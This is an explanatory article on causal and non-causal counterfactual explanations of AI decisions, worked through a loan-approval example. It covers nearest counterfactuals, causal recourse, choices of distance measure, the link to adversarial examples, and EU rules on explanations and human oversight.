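# Causal and Non-Causal Counterfactual Explanations of AI Decisions for Human Overseers

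## What a counterfactual explanation says and who it is for

A counterfactual explanation of an AI system's decision states what would have had to be different for the system to decide otherwise. Suppose a bank uses a computer model to judge loan applications. The model rejects an applicant who has $25,000 in savings, and the bank writes to her, "Had your savings been $30,000, you would have been approved." *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) defines a counterfactual as a conditional whose first half is false and whose second half describes what would have happened if the first half had been true.

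Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed, largely for practical reasons, that organisations give such sentences to people affected by automated decisions. Even the small neural network they tried the method on had 941 adjustable weights, and a layperson can do very little with a list of them. A counterfactual instead refers to facts about the person, such as her income or exam score.

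The bank's sentence could mean three things. It could be about the form, meaning that the model would have approved the application if the savings box had read 30,000 and every other entry had stayed the same. An applicant would want to know this if the bank had mistyped her savings. The sentence could also be about something she might do, which is to put another $5,000 into the account, with whatever effects that has on the rest of her finances, and apply again. Or it could be about her past. To have $30,000 today, she might have had to earn more for some years, in which case the salary on the form would probably be different too.

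Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that earlier researchers treated a statement of what would have had to be true for a different decision as a statement of what should be true in future, and then gave it to the applicant as a list of things to do. Each of these steps needs its own argument, which depends on how the applicant's circumstances affect one another.

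### The loan example

Karimi and colleagues supply a loan case small enough to work by hand. A model, for present purposes, is a rule that takes in some facts and puts out a decision; in machine learning a computer derives the rule from past data. The facts that go in are the model's input features. This model has two of them, annual salary and savings, and it approves an application if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000.

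The applicant earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000. Her score is 75,000 + 125,000 = $200,000, and the model refuses.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches. With two features, salary and savings, the boundary is a straight line that one can draw on paper through every pair that scores exactly $225,000. The applicant is below the line. Nobody can draw the boundary of a model with thousands of features, and finding the closest point across it takes a computer search. That point, called the nearest counterfactual, is the input closest to the actual one, by some chosen measure of distance, that gets the other decision.

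Everything so far happens inside the bank's computer. In the world outside, salary and savings are connected. People in this example save 30 percent of their salary, and the remainder of what they have comes from something personal to them:

savings = 0.3 × salary + personal factor.

Thirty percent of $75,000 is $22,500, so the applicant's personal factor is $2,500. The form doesn't record this factor, which might represent a small inheritance or a habit of cooking at home.

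An equation of this kind belongs to a structural causal model, a set of equations that state how each variable depends on its causes and on unobserved background factors. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) takes its formal definition of such a model from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model consists of background variables, whose values come from outside the model; variables that the model accounts for; and a function that fixes the value of each variable the model accounts for. In the loan case, the model accounts for salary and savings, and the personal factor is a background variable. The equation describes cause and effect in one direction only, so a higher salary produces higher savings, but a deposit into the account does not change the salary.

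An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. Formally, it replaces that variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. If somebody sets the applicant's savings to $30,000, the 30 percent rule no longer determines her savings, and her salary stays the same because it is a cause of savings, not an effect. If somebody sets her salary instead, the savings rule still applies and her savings change too. For the bank's letter as written, editing the form and acting in the world therefore give the same salary and savings, because no other entry on the form depends on savings. For a letter about salary, the two would give different savings, because editing the salary entry leaves the savings entry unchanged.

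The reading about her past can be taken in two ways. If laws and starting conditions together fix everything that happens, something could have been different only if a law had been broken or the conditions had been different. An intervention breaks a law by suspending the savings equation, and it keeps the personal factor at $2,500. A backtracking counterfactual keeps the equation and works back to the salary or personal factor that would have produced savings of $30,000. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that the proposal by Wachter and colleagues does neither, because it holds the other features at their actual values. They also review psychological experiments in which people switched between the two causal readings and were more inclined to backtrack when the question was about causes than when it was about effects. The bank therefore cannot count on its reader to choose the meaning it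 intended.

### What "non-causal" means

Researchers often describe nearest counterfactuals as non-causal. Wachter and colleagues, who introduced the method, concede that they use no causal model and "make naive assumptions that variables are independent of one another". One of their reasons is that a person checking her file for mistakes is looking for errors that don't affect each other, since a clerk who mistypes her savings does not change her salary. Another is that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to convey to the public. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, formally states the assumption that no input feature is a direct cause of another, and remarks that it "rarely holds". Chou and colleagues reviewed the main algorithms and concluded that the resulting explanations offer spurious correlations instead of causes and effects.

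This last verdict conflates a person's true features with the corresponding values entered into the algorithm, which Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. The two are normally equal, but one can change the number in the file without changing the money in the account. The number in the file is a cause of the output, however salary and savings affect each other in the world. If one changes 25,000 to 30,000 and runs the model again, it approves because of the change. A nearest counterfactual is therefore a true causal claim about the model. It is non-causal only in that it ignores how the features affect each other outside the model.

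A toy case from the same paper shows why it matters to set an input directly. A model has two yes-or-no inputs and uses only the first, but the two always agree in the data. If an analyst measures the second input's importance from cases where it happens to take a given value, the output varies with it, and the analyst credits this unused input with moving the output up or down by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the analyst instead sets the second input and lets the first vary as it normally would, the credit is zero, which is correct. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines counterfactual questions similarly: what the output would have been under a different intervention, given what actually occurred and with all other external factors unchanged.

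The complaint by Chou and colleagues does apply to explanation methods that approximate the original model with a simpler one and then explain the simpler one. An edit that changes the simpler model's output might not change the original model's output.

A model can also depend on an input that it should ignore. Wachter and colleagues mention somebody who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. "Had he not been a Capricorn, she would have trusted him less" is then true of her, though star signs have no bearing on honesty. Beckers gives a banking example in which only customers with more than a million in savings rent a safety deposit box, so a model trained on their records might learn to approve everyone who has one. Recording that an applicant has a box would then turn a refusal into an approval. It would be absurd to advise an applicant to rent a box, but anyone responsible for the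 model would want to know that it relies on this input.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The bank's letter could be clear and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. "Your savings were too low" sounds reasonable whatever the model did, but if the applicant's postcode had decided the outcome, the letter would be plausible and unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. An explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the model may be the worst case.

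A reader cannot detect an unfaithful explanation by reading it carefully, because somebody who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need one. Better decisions by the reader do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever its answer is right, and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, though the highlights have no connection with how the system reached its answers.

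They also think an explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, because it is an approximation and loses information, and they ask for a measure of how faithful it is. The field has not settled on one. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use indirect tests. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

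Counterfactual explanations have the advantage that anyone with access to the model can check them by running it on the changed input. If the decision changes, the explanation is valid. The explanation in the bank's letter is valid because $75,000 + 5 × $30,000 is exactly $225,000. This check only shows how the model behaves at a single point, but that may be all an applicant needs.

### The applicant and the overseer

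Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help the person affected by a decision understand it, contest it, and learn what she could change to get a better result next time. European law has moved some way towards these aims. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that it could be appropriate to inform such a person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a description of a counterfactual explanation. Merely giving her the algorithm would not be enough. The EU's AI Act also gives affected persons a right, for many high-risk uses, to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements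 of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*).

An overseer is a person who reviews the system's decisions and can correct, reject or stop them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who do a task with an AI system from those who oversee the task. In its hospital example, radiologists use a tool that flags bleeding in brain scans, while a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and a safety officer watches for changes in the tool's behaviour. At the bank, someone in a role like the senior radiologist's might review individual refusals, and someone in a role like the safety officer's might compare thousands of them.

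The AI Act also treats this role separately. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers of high-risk systems must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to their tendency to rely on the system too much. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, the obligations take effect on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

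The applicant wants her loan, so one workable change that would get it approved is enough for her. An overseer has no stake in that loan and wants to find improper grounds for decisions, including approvals, where no one has a reason to complain. The tick for the safety deposit box doesn't help the applicant, but it is the kind of ground the overseer is looking for. A counterfactual can reveal such a ground, but Wachter and colleagues warn that if it leaves an attribute such as race unchanged, one cannot infer that race played no part in the decision.

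An overseer also has to predict the model's future decisions. Beckers builds on the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that a good explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions over a range of possible changes. The bank's letter answers one such question about one applicant. A reviewer cannot tell from the letter alone what the model will decide for the next applicant, who earns $90,000 and has saved $20,000.

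The overseer must also decide whether to step in. According to Gaube and colleagues, this depends on having enough understanding to recognise that action is necessary and enough control to carry it out. An explanation can help only with the understanding. A reviewer who sees exactly what is wrong with a refusal but has no authority to reverse it still bears responsibility for it.

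## Nearest counterfactuals and how they are computed

The nearest-counterfactual method came out of a legal dispute. In 2017 the European Union was about to apply its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and lawyers disagreed about whether it gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues thought it gave no binding right, because it mentions such an explanation only in a recital, a part of the text without legal force. They also saw that a model's weights are hard to explain to a layperson, and that companies want to protect trade secrets and stop applicants from gaming the system. A counterfactual avoids these obstacles because it does not describe how the model works. They proposed giving counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not the law required an explanation.

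### Searching for the nearest input

Computing a counterfactual means turning "as small a change as possible" into a formula. Let x be the applicant's actual data, x′ a changed version of it, and f the model. The nearest counterfactual is the x′ that solves this problem:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The loan applicant's case can be worked out by hand. The bank's letter gave one way to cross the boundary, which was to have savings of $30,000. If only her salary changes, it has to reach $100,000, because her score is $25,000 short and each extra dollar of salary adds only $1 to the score.

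Changing both salary and savings can give a nearer counterfactual than changing either alone. Under Euclidean (straight-line) distance, the shortest route to the boundary meets it at a right angle, which here means adding $5 to savings for every $1 added to salary. Each such step raises the score by 1 + 5 × 5 = 26, so the required increase of 25,000 takes about 962 steps. The nearest counterfactual is therefore a salary of about $75,962 with savings of about $29,808. It lies about $4,903 from her data, slightly closer than the $5,000 change in savings alone.

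Most models do not have a straight boundary, and for these Wachter and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. They look for the x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + distance(x, x′),

where f(x′) is now the model's numerical score and y′ is the score they want. The first term is large while the score is far from the target, and the number λ sets how heavily this counts against distance. The computer finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the score is close enough.

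For each λ, the method uses gradient search: it finds the small change to the features that would most reduce the total, makes that change, and repeats. Neural network training works the same way, but it adjusts the model's weights, whereas this search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts one person's data. The search can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

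Gradient search cannot prove that no nearer counterfactual exists. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) gets such proofs from a satisfiability solver, a program that either finds values meeting a set of logical conditions or proves that there are none. The solver checks whether any input within a given distance gets a different decision. For the loan applicant, it finds such an input within $10,000 and within $5,000, and proves that none exists within $2,500. Repeatedly halving the remaining interval locates the nearest counterfactual, at $4,903, to any desired accuracy. The approach works for any model and any distance that can be written as a fairly ordinary computer program.

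Karimi and colleagues list several other techniques, including shortest paths through a graph, genetic algorithms, and searching a growing sphere around the applicant's data until it contains a point that gets a different decision. These techniques all solve much the same problem, so the explanation depends far more on which changes the search permits and how it measures them than on which technique is used.

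### Limits on what may change

A search can return people who could not exist unless the values it may use are limited. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. The data coded white students as 0 and black students as 1. With Euclidean distance, the search returned a race of −0.3 for one black student. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned a grade-point average of 8.4 for a white student whose real average was 2.7.

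Plausibility limits exclude unrealistic inputs. The simplest limit keeps every feature within the range seen in the training data. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) uses integer programming, a technique for optimising when some quantities must be whole numbers, to guarantee that the counterfactual has the same form as the original data. A stricter limit requires the changed input to resemble real cases. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that trains a second model to compress records into a short code and turn codes back into realistic records. The search then changes the code instead of the record. What counts as realistic depends on the second model, which adds another possible source of error.

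A plausible change can still be impossible for the person concerned, such as a 50-year-old becoming 30. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs that she can act on. They give each feature a set of permitted changes. For example, age cannot change, a doctorate can be gained but not lost, and the number of credit cards must be a whole number. An integer program then finds the easiest permitted combination of changes that alters the decision, or proves that none exists. This took less than a tenth of a second per person in their experiments. The proof is available only for linear models, which add up weighted features as the bank's does.

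A proof that no permitted change would reverse a decision helps overseers as well as applicants. Ustun and colleagues audited models trained on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers. Models with nearly the same accuracy differed considerably in how many people they left with no way of getting approved. The researchers traced the problem to a feature recording whether a customer had ever defaulted on a loan, and suggested replacing it with one for recent defaults only. An overseer would have had difficulty finding this feature by reading refusal letters one at a time.

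However, limits chosen for the applicant's benefit can hide a model's use of race or age from the overseer. If the search may not alter these features, no counterfactual will mention them, however much the model relies on them. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that explanations built around what is easiest to change might persuade people that a decision depended on factors under their control when it actually depended on race. In the law-school experiment, the search could change race. Once Wachter and colleagues had restricted race to its two real values, the counterfactuals for the black students in their examples changed the student's race to white. Someone auditing a model should therefore let the search change such features.

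### How the distance decides the explanation

Measured in dollars, $30,000 in savings is a nearer counterfactual for the loan applicant than a salary of $100,000, because it requires a change of $5,000 rather than $25,000. But this treats a dollar of yearly pay as equivalent to a dollar in the bank, for no good reason. A common remedy is to divide each change by the feature's spread, which is how much it typically varies from person to person. Suppose the spread is $30,000 for salaries and $5,000 for savings. The salary change is then 25,000 ÷ 30,000, or about 0.83 spreads, and the savings change is 1 spread, so the salary counterfactual is now nearer, although the applicant and the model are the same as before.

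Researchers also disagree about how to combine changes in several features. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding them up, after dividing each one by its median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values do not distort. Adding tends to concentrate the whole change in one or two features, which makes for a shorter sentence. In the loan case, one spread of salary adds 30,000 to the score and one spread of savings adds only 25,000, so the cheapest route uses salary alone. Straight-line distance favours a mixture. The two ways of combining changes and the two scales give four different nearest counterfactuals:

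| How one measures distance | Salary needed | Savings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, in dollars | $75,962 | $29,808 |
| Straight line, in spreads | $89,754 | $27,049 |
| Sum of changes, in dollars | $75,000 | $30,000 |
| Sum of changes, in spreads | $100,000 | $25,000 |

Apart from rounding, every row is on the decision boundary and is therefore a valid explanation. The table shows only some of the possible explanations. With straight-line distance, one can make any mixture of a higher salary and higher savings on the boundary the nearest by choosing suitable spreads. The law-school results also depended on the distance measure. Plain Euclidean distance gave one student a counterfactual with an impossible grade-point average of 8.4. When Wachter and colleagues switched to their recommended measure, her counterfactual kept her real average and raised her exam score from 18.3 to 34.9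 instead.

Ustun and colleagues measure changes in percentiles, so moving from the middle of the income range to the top tenth counts as 40 points, whatever the currency. By default, this assumes that one percentile is equally hard to gain in every feature. For the lists of options they would give to applicants, they propose a version in which the same percentile gain counts as a larger change near the top, because going from the 90th percentile to the 95th is harder than going from the 50th to the 55th. That is sensible, but it relies on a judgment about people's lives that can't be derived from the model.

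The same thing happens with real data and published software. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares the output of ten counterfactual algorithms for one applicant in an Australian credit dataset. The explanations vary widely, and switching between algorithms can make any feature appear. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) reports more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual under a common type of model. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), part of the cause is that each method defines a minimal change differently.

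Whoever chooses the distance measure therefore determines which explanation is given. Running the model on the changed input will not reveal that choice, because every candidate counterfactual changes the decision. Even a careless choice can mislead. If two branches of the bank use software with different distance measures, a reviewer might think one applicant was refused because of salary and another because of savings, when the model treated them identically.

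Barocas and colleagues object that scaling by spread reflects the data and ignores the person's circumstances. One lender's data might equate a year in the job with $5,000 of annual income and a competitor's with $10,000, so the two could give the same applicant different explanations. She cares how much money, effort and time a change would take, which the lender mostly doesn't know. It could find out more by collecting data about her health, family and plans, but that would invade the privacy of someone whose autonomy the explanation is supposed to serve.

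They identify three further assumptions behind these explanations:

- A change in a feature corresponds to something the person can do. Taking a better-paid job raises her income but also resets her length of employment, so the advice can fail.
- The loan is the only thing at stake. Advice to stay in a job might cost someone the better health insurance that another employer offers.
- The model stays the same over time, gives only yes-or-no answers, and responds consistently as a feature rises. A model might instead favour people who have spent two to four years in their job over people who have spent five or more.

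The last of these matters to an overseer as well as to an applicant. A reviewer who reads "had you been in your job for two years, you would have been approved" will expect the model to approve somebody with six years, and may be wrong. Many lenders also set an interest rate, so they must decide which rate the counterfactual aims for. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could choose the rate that earns it the most.

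Counterfactuals can differ from the reasons that American lenders have long had to give when they refuse credit. One officially suggested method compares the applicant with people who only just passed, and reports the features on which she falls furthest below their average. This method identifies what counted most against her, whereas a counterfactual identifies what would be easiest to fix. An applicant with a bankruptcy on file and slightly low savings could get "bankruptcy" from the lending method and "savings" from a counterfactual.

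At a minimum, Barocas and colleagues want organisations to disclose how they generate explanations. The bank would have to state the distance measure, the scales and the features that the search could change. Giving people many alternative counterfactuals would also help, but Barocas and colleagues expect companies to resist, because enough of them would allow an outsider to reconstruct the model. That is little reason to withhold them from an overseer who works inside the bank and already has access to the model.

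### The likeness to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In one well-known case, researchers 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that solving the same optimisation problem can produce both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. He imagines a loan applicant who gets approved by claiming two more pets than she has.

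In simple cases the two are numerically identical. DeepFool, a standard attack, divides the shortfall in the score by the squared length of the model's gradient and moves the input by that multiple of the gradient. In the bank's model the gradient is the pair of weights (1, 5), whose squared length is 26. DeepFool therefore adds $962 to salary and $4,808 to savings, which is the Euclidean counterfactual. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, DeepFool and the method of Wachter and colleagues coincide wherever a linear model approximates the real one.

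This raises the question of whether such a change explains anything. Wachter and colleagues had already called adversarial examples counterfactuals "by a different name", but they noted that attacks tend to make tiny changes to a great many features and that the altered images do not quite look like real images to a model. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that generating adversarial examples and generating counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent. According to Freiesleben, they argue that a poor choice of distance still yields a possible explanation, and that people have carried out attacks with real objects. They think the difference lies in what the inputs mean. A reader can understand a change to "savings" but not a change to thousands of separate pixels.

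Freiesleben replies that a counterfactual, unlike an adversarial example, does not have to be misclassified. In Freiesleben's thought experiment, a classifier never makes mistakes. Altering a picture of a 3 until this classifier calls it a 9 would still produce a counterfactual, but not an adversarial example, because the picture would really show a 9 by then.

This argument separates the two concepts, but it does not help anyone who has only the output of a search. The formula does not include the correct answer, so an overseer has to ask separately whether the model would be right to approve the changed applicant. If two imaginary pets are enough to get a loan, the counterfactual shows a fault in the model, as the safety deposit box counterfactual did.

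Freiesleben's second distinction is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input, while an attack need only be close enough. Suppose a search returns an applicant with savings of $30,000 and also changes the applicant's gender from female to male. The model approves this applicant, so the explanation is valid, but a reader would conclude that gender played a part even if the model does not use it. Requiring the smallest possible change removes the irrelevant change in gender. A reviewer who doubts that a search found the smallest change can undo each change in turn and rerun the model.

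### What the Court of Justice said about varied data

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case of the Austrian customer and her €10 phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised the right to an explanation that Wachter and colleagues could not find in the GDPR. The court held that the regulation's right of access includes "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. Dun & Bradstreet, the company that scored her, had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information the company gave her even suggested that she was creditworthy.

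An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose its mathematical formula, the value it gave the woman it had scored on each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice rejected both the bare formula and a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.

The judgment permits a counterfactual explanation but does not require one. It states that the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" that telling the customer the effect of a variation in her data is sufficiently transparent and intelligible, which leaves the decision to that court. The judgment also requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used. A single sentence about savings would probably not meet that requirement if the model also used her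 age and address.

The judgment also does not specify which variation a company should report, how to measure its size, or which features may change, so a company that follows this suggestion still chooses among all the true counterfactuals. If the company claims that a fuller account would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

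## Causal recourse and the effects of acting in the world

Suppose the bank tells the loan applicant that a salary of $100,000 would have got her the loan. That is true of the model as long as her savings stay at $25,000. But if she finds a job at that salary, her savings will grow, because she saves 30 percent of what she earns. She will end up well above the boundary, so a smaller raise would have been enough. To find the right raise, the bank has to work out how a raise would change her finances as well as how the model would evaluate them.

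### Working out what an action leads to

Pearl's method for this has three steps, which Karimi and colleagues apply to loan advice:

1. Infer the background factors (abduction). The applicant's personal factor is 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = $2,500.
2. Set the variable (action). Replace whatever determined her salary with a fixed value, say $85,000, and leave the savings equation alone.
3. Recompute the effects (prediction). Her savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

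Her new score is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, which is just enough for the model to approve her. Researchers call the new pair of values a structural counterfactual. She needs a $10,000 raise to reach them, compared with $25,000 to reach the salary in the bank's statement.

The $85,000 figure counts both ways salary affects the score. Each extra dollar of salary adds $1 directly. It also adds 30 cents to savings, which the model multiplies by five, adding another $1.50. Each extra dollar of salary therefore adds $2.50 to the score, so closing the $25,000 gap takes $10,000 more in salary.

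When the background factors are simply added on, as they are here, the three steps reduce to one formula for any feature that the person does not set herself:

new value = old value + g(new values of its causes) − g(old values of its causes),

where g is the part of the feature's equation that depends on its causes. For savings this gives 25,000 + 25,500 − 22,500 = $28,000, and the personal factor has dropped out. The method needs equations for which a person's data pin down her background factors. It also assumes that no hidden factor influences two features at once. If ill health held down both salaries and savings, the 30 percent in the equation might partly reflect health, and a raise would add less to her savings than the bank expected.

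Causal recourse is the smallest intervention that changes the decision once its effects on other features are counted. Which intervention is smallest depends on how changes are scaled. Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the feature's range in the data and count only the changes that the person makes herself. On this measure, the nearest counterfactual is savings of $30,000, but reaching it takes a change about twice as large as the $10,000 raise. In dollars, it takes the smaller change, because she would have to add only $5,000 to her savings. A causal model can predict the effects of a raise, but the bank still has to judge how hard a raise is to get.

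The same researchers tested the method on German credit records, using causal equations estimated by linear regression. The decision model classed a 32-year-old man as a risky customer for credit of $1,938 over 24 months. His nearest counterfactual changed only his age, to 38. Causal recourse was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which, according to the estimated equations, would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the researchers' measure, this took 42 percent less effort than waiting until he was 38. Across 50 people whom the model had turned down, following the nearest counterfactual took on average 39 percent more effort than causal recourse with one type of decision model, and 65 percent more with another.

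Accounting for the effects of actions also changes which features a search may alter. A person can't set her credit score directly, but it may rise when her salary or savings do, so the search should let the score change as a result of other changes but not recommend changing it directly. If a feature must stay fixed, the search can't change its causes either. Karimi and colleagues say, for example, that keeping race fixed rules out changes to birthplace.

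An intervention as defined so far cuts a variable off from its causes, which is often unrealistic. If the applicant borrows money from her family, she will presumably keep saving 30 percent of her salary. Karimi and colleagues therefore also allow additive interventions, which add an amount to a variable and keep its equation. A raise of $5,000 together with $2,500 from her family would bring her savings to $29,000 and her score to exactly $225,000. The analyst must decide which kind of intervention an action is before the search begins, because the equations do not determine this.

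### When copying a nearest counterfactual works

The bank's original letter, about savings of $30,000, needed no causal model, because nothing else on the form depends on savings.

Suppose a person sets every feature that differs in her nearest counterfactual to the value given there. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, this guarantees her the other decision if and only if the features she sets have no effect on the features she leaves alone.

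The proof uses the formula above. The features she sets have the right values by construction. If no other feature depends on them, the causes of the other features are unchanged, so the two g terms cancel and those features keep their old values. She has then reached the nearest counterfactual, which gets the other decision by definition. If another feature does depend on one she has set, its value will generally change too, so she ends up at a different point. The proof sets aside the rare equations that are flat over the range in question.

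If following the advice leaves the applicant with different values from those in the counterfactual, approval is no longer guaranteed, but she may still get the loan. If she earns $100,000 as advised, her savings rise to $32,500 and her score to $262,500. That is $37,500 above the boundary, so she gets the loan. The only flaw in the advice is that a smaller increase in income would have been enough.

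Karimi and colleagues also describe a case in which the advice can fail. An agricultural team wants to increase the yield of its rice paddy, mainly by choosing where to put it. The advice from a nearest counterfactual might be to choose a higher site and keep everything else the same. But temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude. Suppose the model's predicted yield rises by two units for each 100 metres gained and falls by three for each degree lost. Moving the paddy up 100 metres would then lower the prediction by one unit, even though the model correctly predicts a higher yield for a paddy that is higher and equally warm.

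The team could achieve the nearest counterfactual by keeping the temperature constant, for example with a climate-controlled greenhouse. But a greenhouse costs money, and the distance formula doesn't include that cost because it only counts features that change.

If the causal model is correct, causal recourse never takes more effort than making the changes shown in the nearest counterfactual, where those changes would work, because the search for the easiest action includes that option.

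### When the causal model is only partly known

A bank might know that salary affects savings without knowing by how much. Experts can often draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, but the equations that give the size of those effects are harder to get. Suppose the applicant actually saves 25 percent of any extra pay. After her raise to $85,000 she has $27,500 in savings, her score is $222,500, and the bank turns her down again. A small error in the equations can make causal recourse fail like this because the easiest successful action tends to end right on the decision boundary.

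Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that if an action affects other features, no amount or type of data is in general enough to guarantee its result without the true equations.

Their proof uses two causal models that no data can tell apart. Both contain a hidden number that is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10 (or any other maximum). In certain circumstances, one feature equals the hidden number under model A and 10 minus the hidden number under model B. Since all values are equally likely, the feature has the same distribution under both models, and even a randomised experiment gives the same results. Suppose a person is in other circumstances, and her data show that her hidden number is 0. Had she been in the first circumstances, the feature would have been 0 under model A and 10 under model B. Finding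 out which is right would require observing the same person in both circumstances at once.

Even the true equations may not be enough. In this example, other people's data show only that the hidden number is above 0, so nobody can predict exactly what would happen to them.

Karimi and colleagues therefore aim for a high probability of success instead of a guarantee. They offer two methods, both of which require a correct causal graph and no hidden common causes.

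One method averages over possible equations. It treats each feature as an unknown function of its causes plus random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, and it gives more weight to functions that fit the data well. Each possible function gives a different prediction for the applicant, so the result is a range of scores. The method then looks for the cheapest action that satisfies

average score − k × standard deviation of the score ≥ 0.5,

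where 0.5 is the approval threshold and a larger k gives a wider safety margin.

The other method assumes nothing about the form of the equations. It estimates the action's average result among people who match the applicant on every feature that the action cannot affect. If the action is getting a raise, the group includes only people of her age, but their savings may differ from hers because a raise affects savings. The advice may therefore suit the group better than it suits her.

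The researchers tested both methods on simulated data, where they knew the true equations and could check how many people would be approved after following the advice. They compared the methods with two simpler approaches that estimate the equations once and treat the estimate as correct.

| How one handles the unknown equations | Linear equations | Curved equations | Noise not simply added | Seven-feature loan case |
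|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear estimate | 100% | 54% | 98% | 19% |
| One flexible estimate | 90% | 91% | 70% | 41% |
| Average over possible equations | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Average over similar people | 89% | 98% | 100% | 94% |

The loan case includes age, education, income and savings, and has both linear and curved relationships. With a linear decision model, four out of five people who followed advice from the linear estimate would have been refused again. The safer advice for this model was more demanding, with an average burden on the researchers' scale of 18.0 when they averaged over equations and 23.7 when they averaged over similar people, compared with 15.8 for advice based on the true equations. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, advice from the single linear estimate already worked for 94 percent of people.

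Karimi and colleagues suggest choosing between the methods according to what the background factors represent. If the applicant's personal factor is a habit of cooking at home, it will probably be the same when she reapplies, so a prediction specific to her makes sense. If it reflects outside conditions that may change before then, the average over similar people may be more appropriate.

### Changing the prediction or changing the fact

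A person can sometimes change a model's prediction without changing the outcome it is meant to predict. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, imagine a hospital that uses a model to screen visitors who have no recent Covid test. The model relies partly on symptoms, because they are good evidence of infection. A coughing visitor could take cough drops, which might get her in without making her any less infectious. She could also get vaccinated, which lowers her risk of infection. König and colleagues call the first action gaming and the second improvement.

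Causal recourse may well recommend the cough drops. They really do reduce coughing, and the method considers only how features affect each other and the prediction. Improvement-focused recourse adds the infection itself to the causal model and looks for the cheapest intervention that changes that. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, write the three searches in matching form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

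| Search | Minimise | Subject to |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | distance(x, x′) | f(x′) = 1 |
| Causal recourse | cost(a) | P(f(x after a) = 1, given x) ≥ target |
| Improvement-focused recourse | cost(a) | P(Y after a = 1, given x) ≥ target |

Here x is the person's data, x′ is a changed version of it, and a is an intervention. A favourable decision is f = 1, and a favourable fact, such as being free of Covid or able to repay a loan, is Y = 1. When the bank knows the equations and can use them to work out the applicant's background factors exactly, as in the loan example, the probability in causal recourse is 0 or 1.

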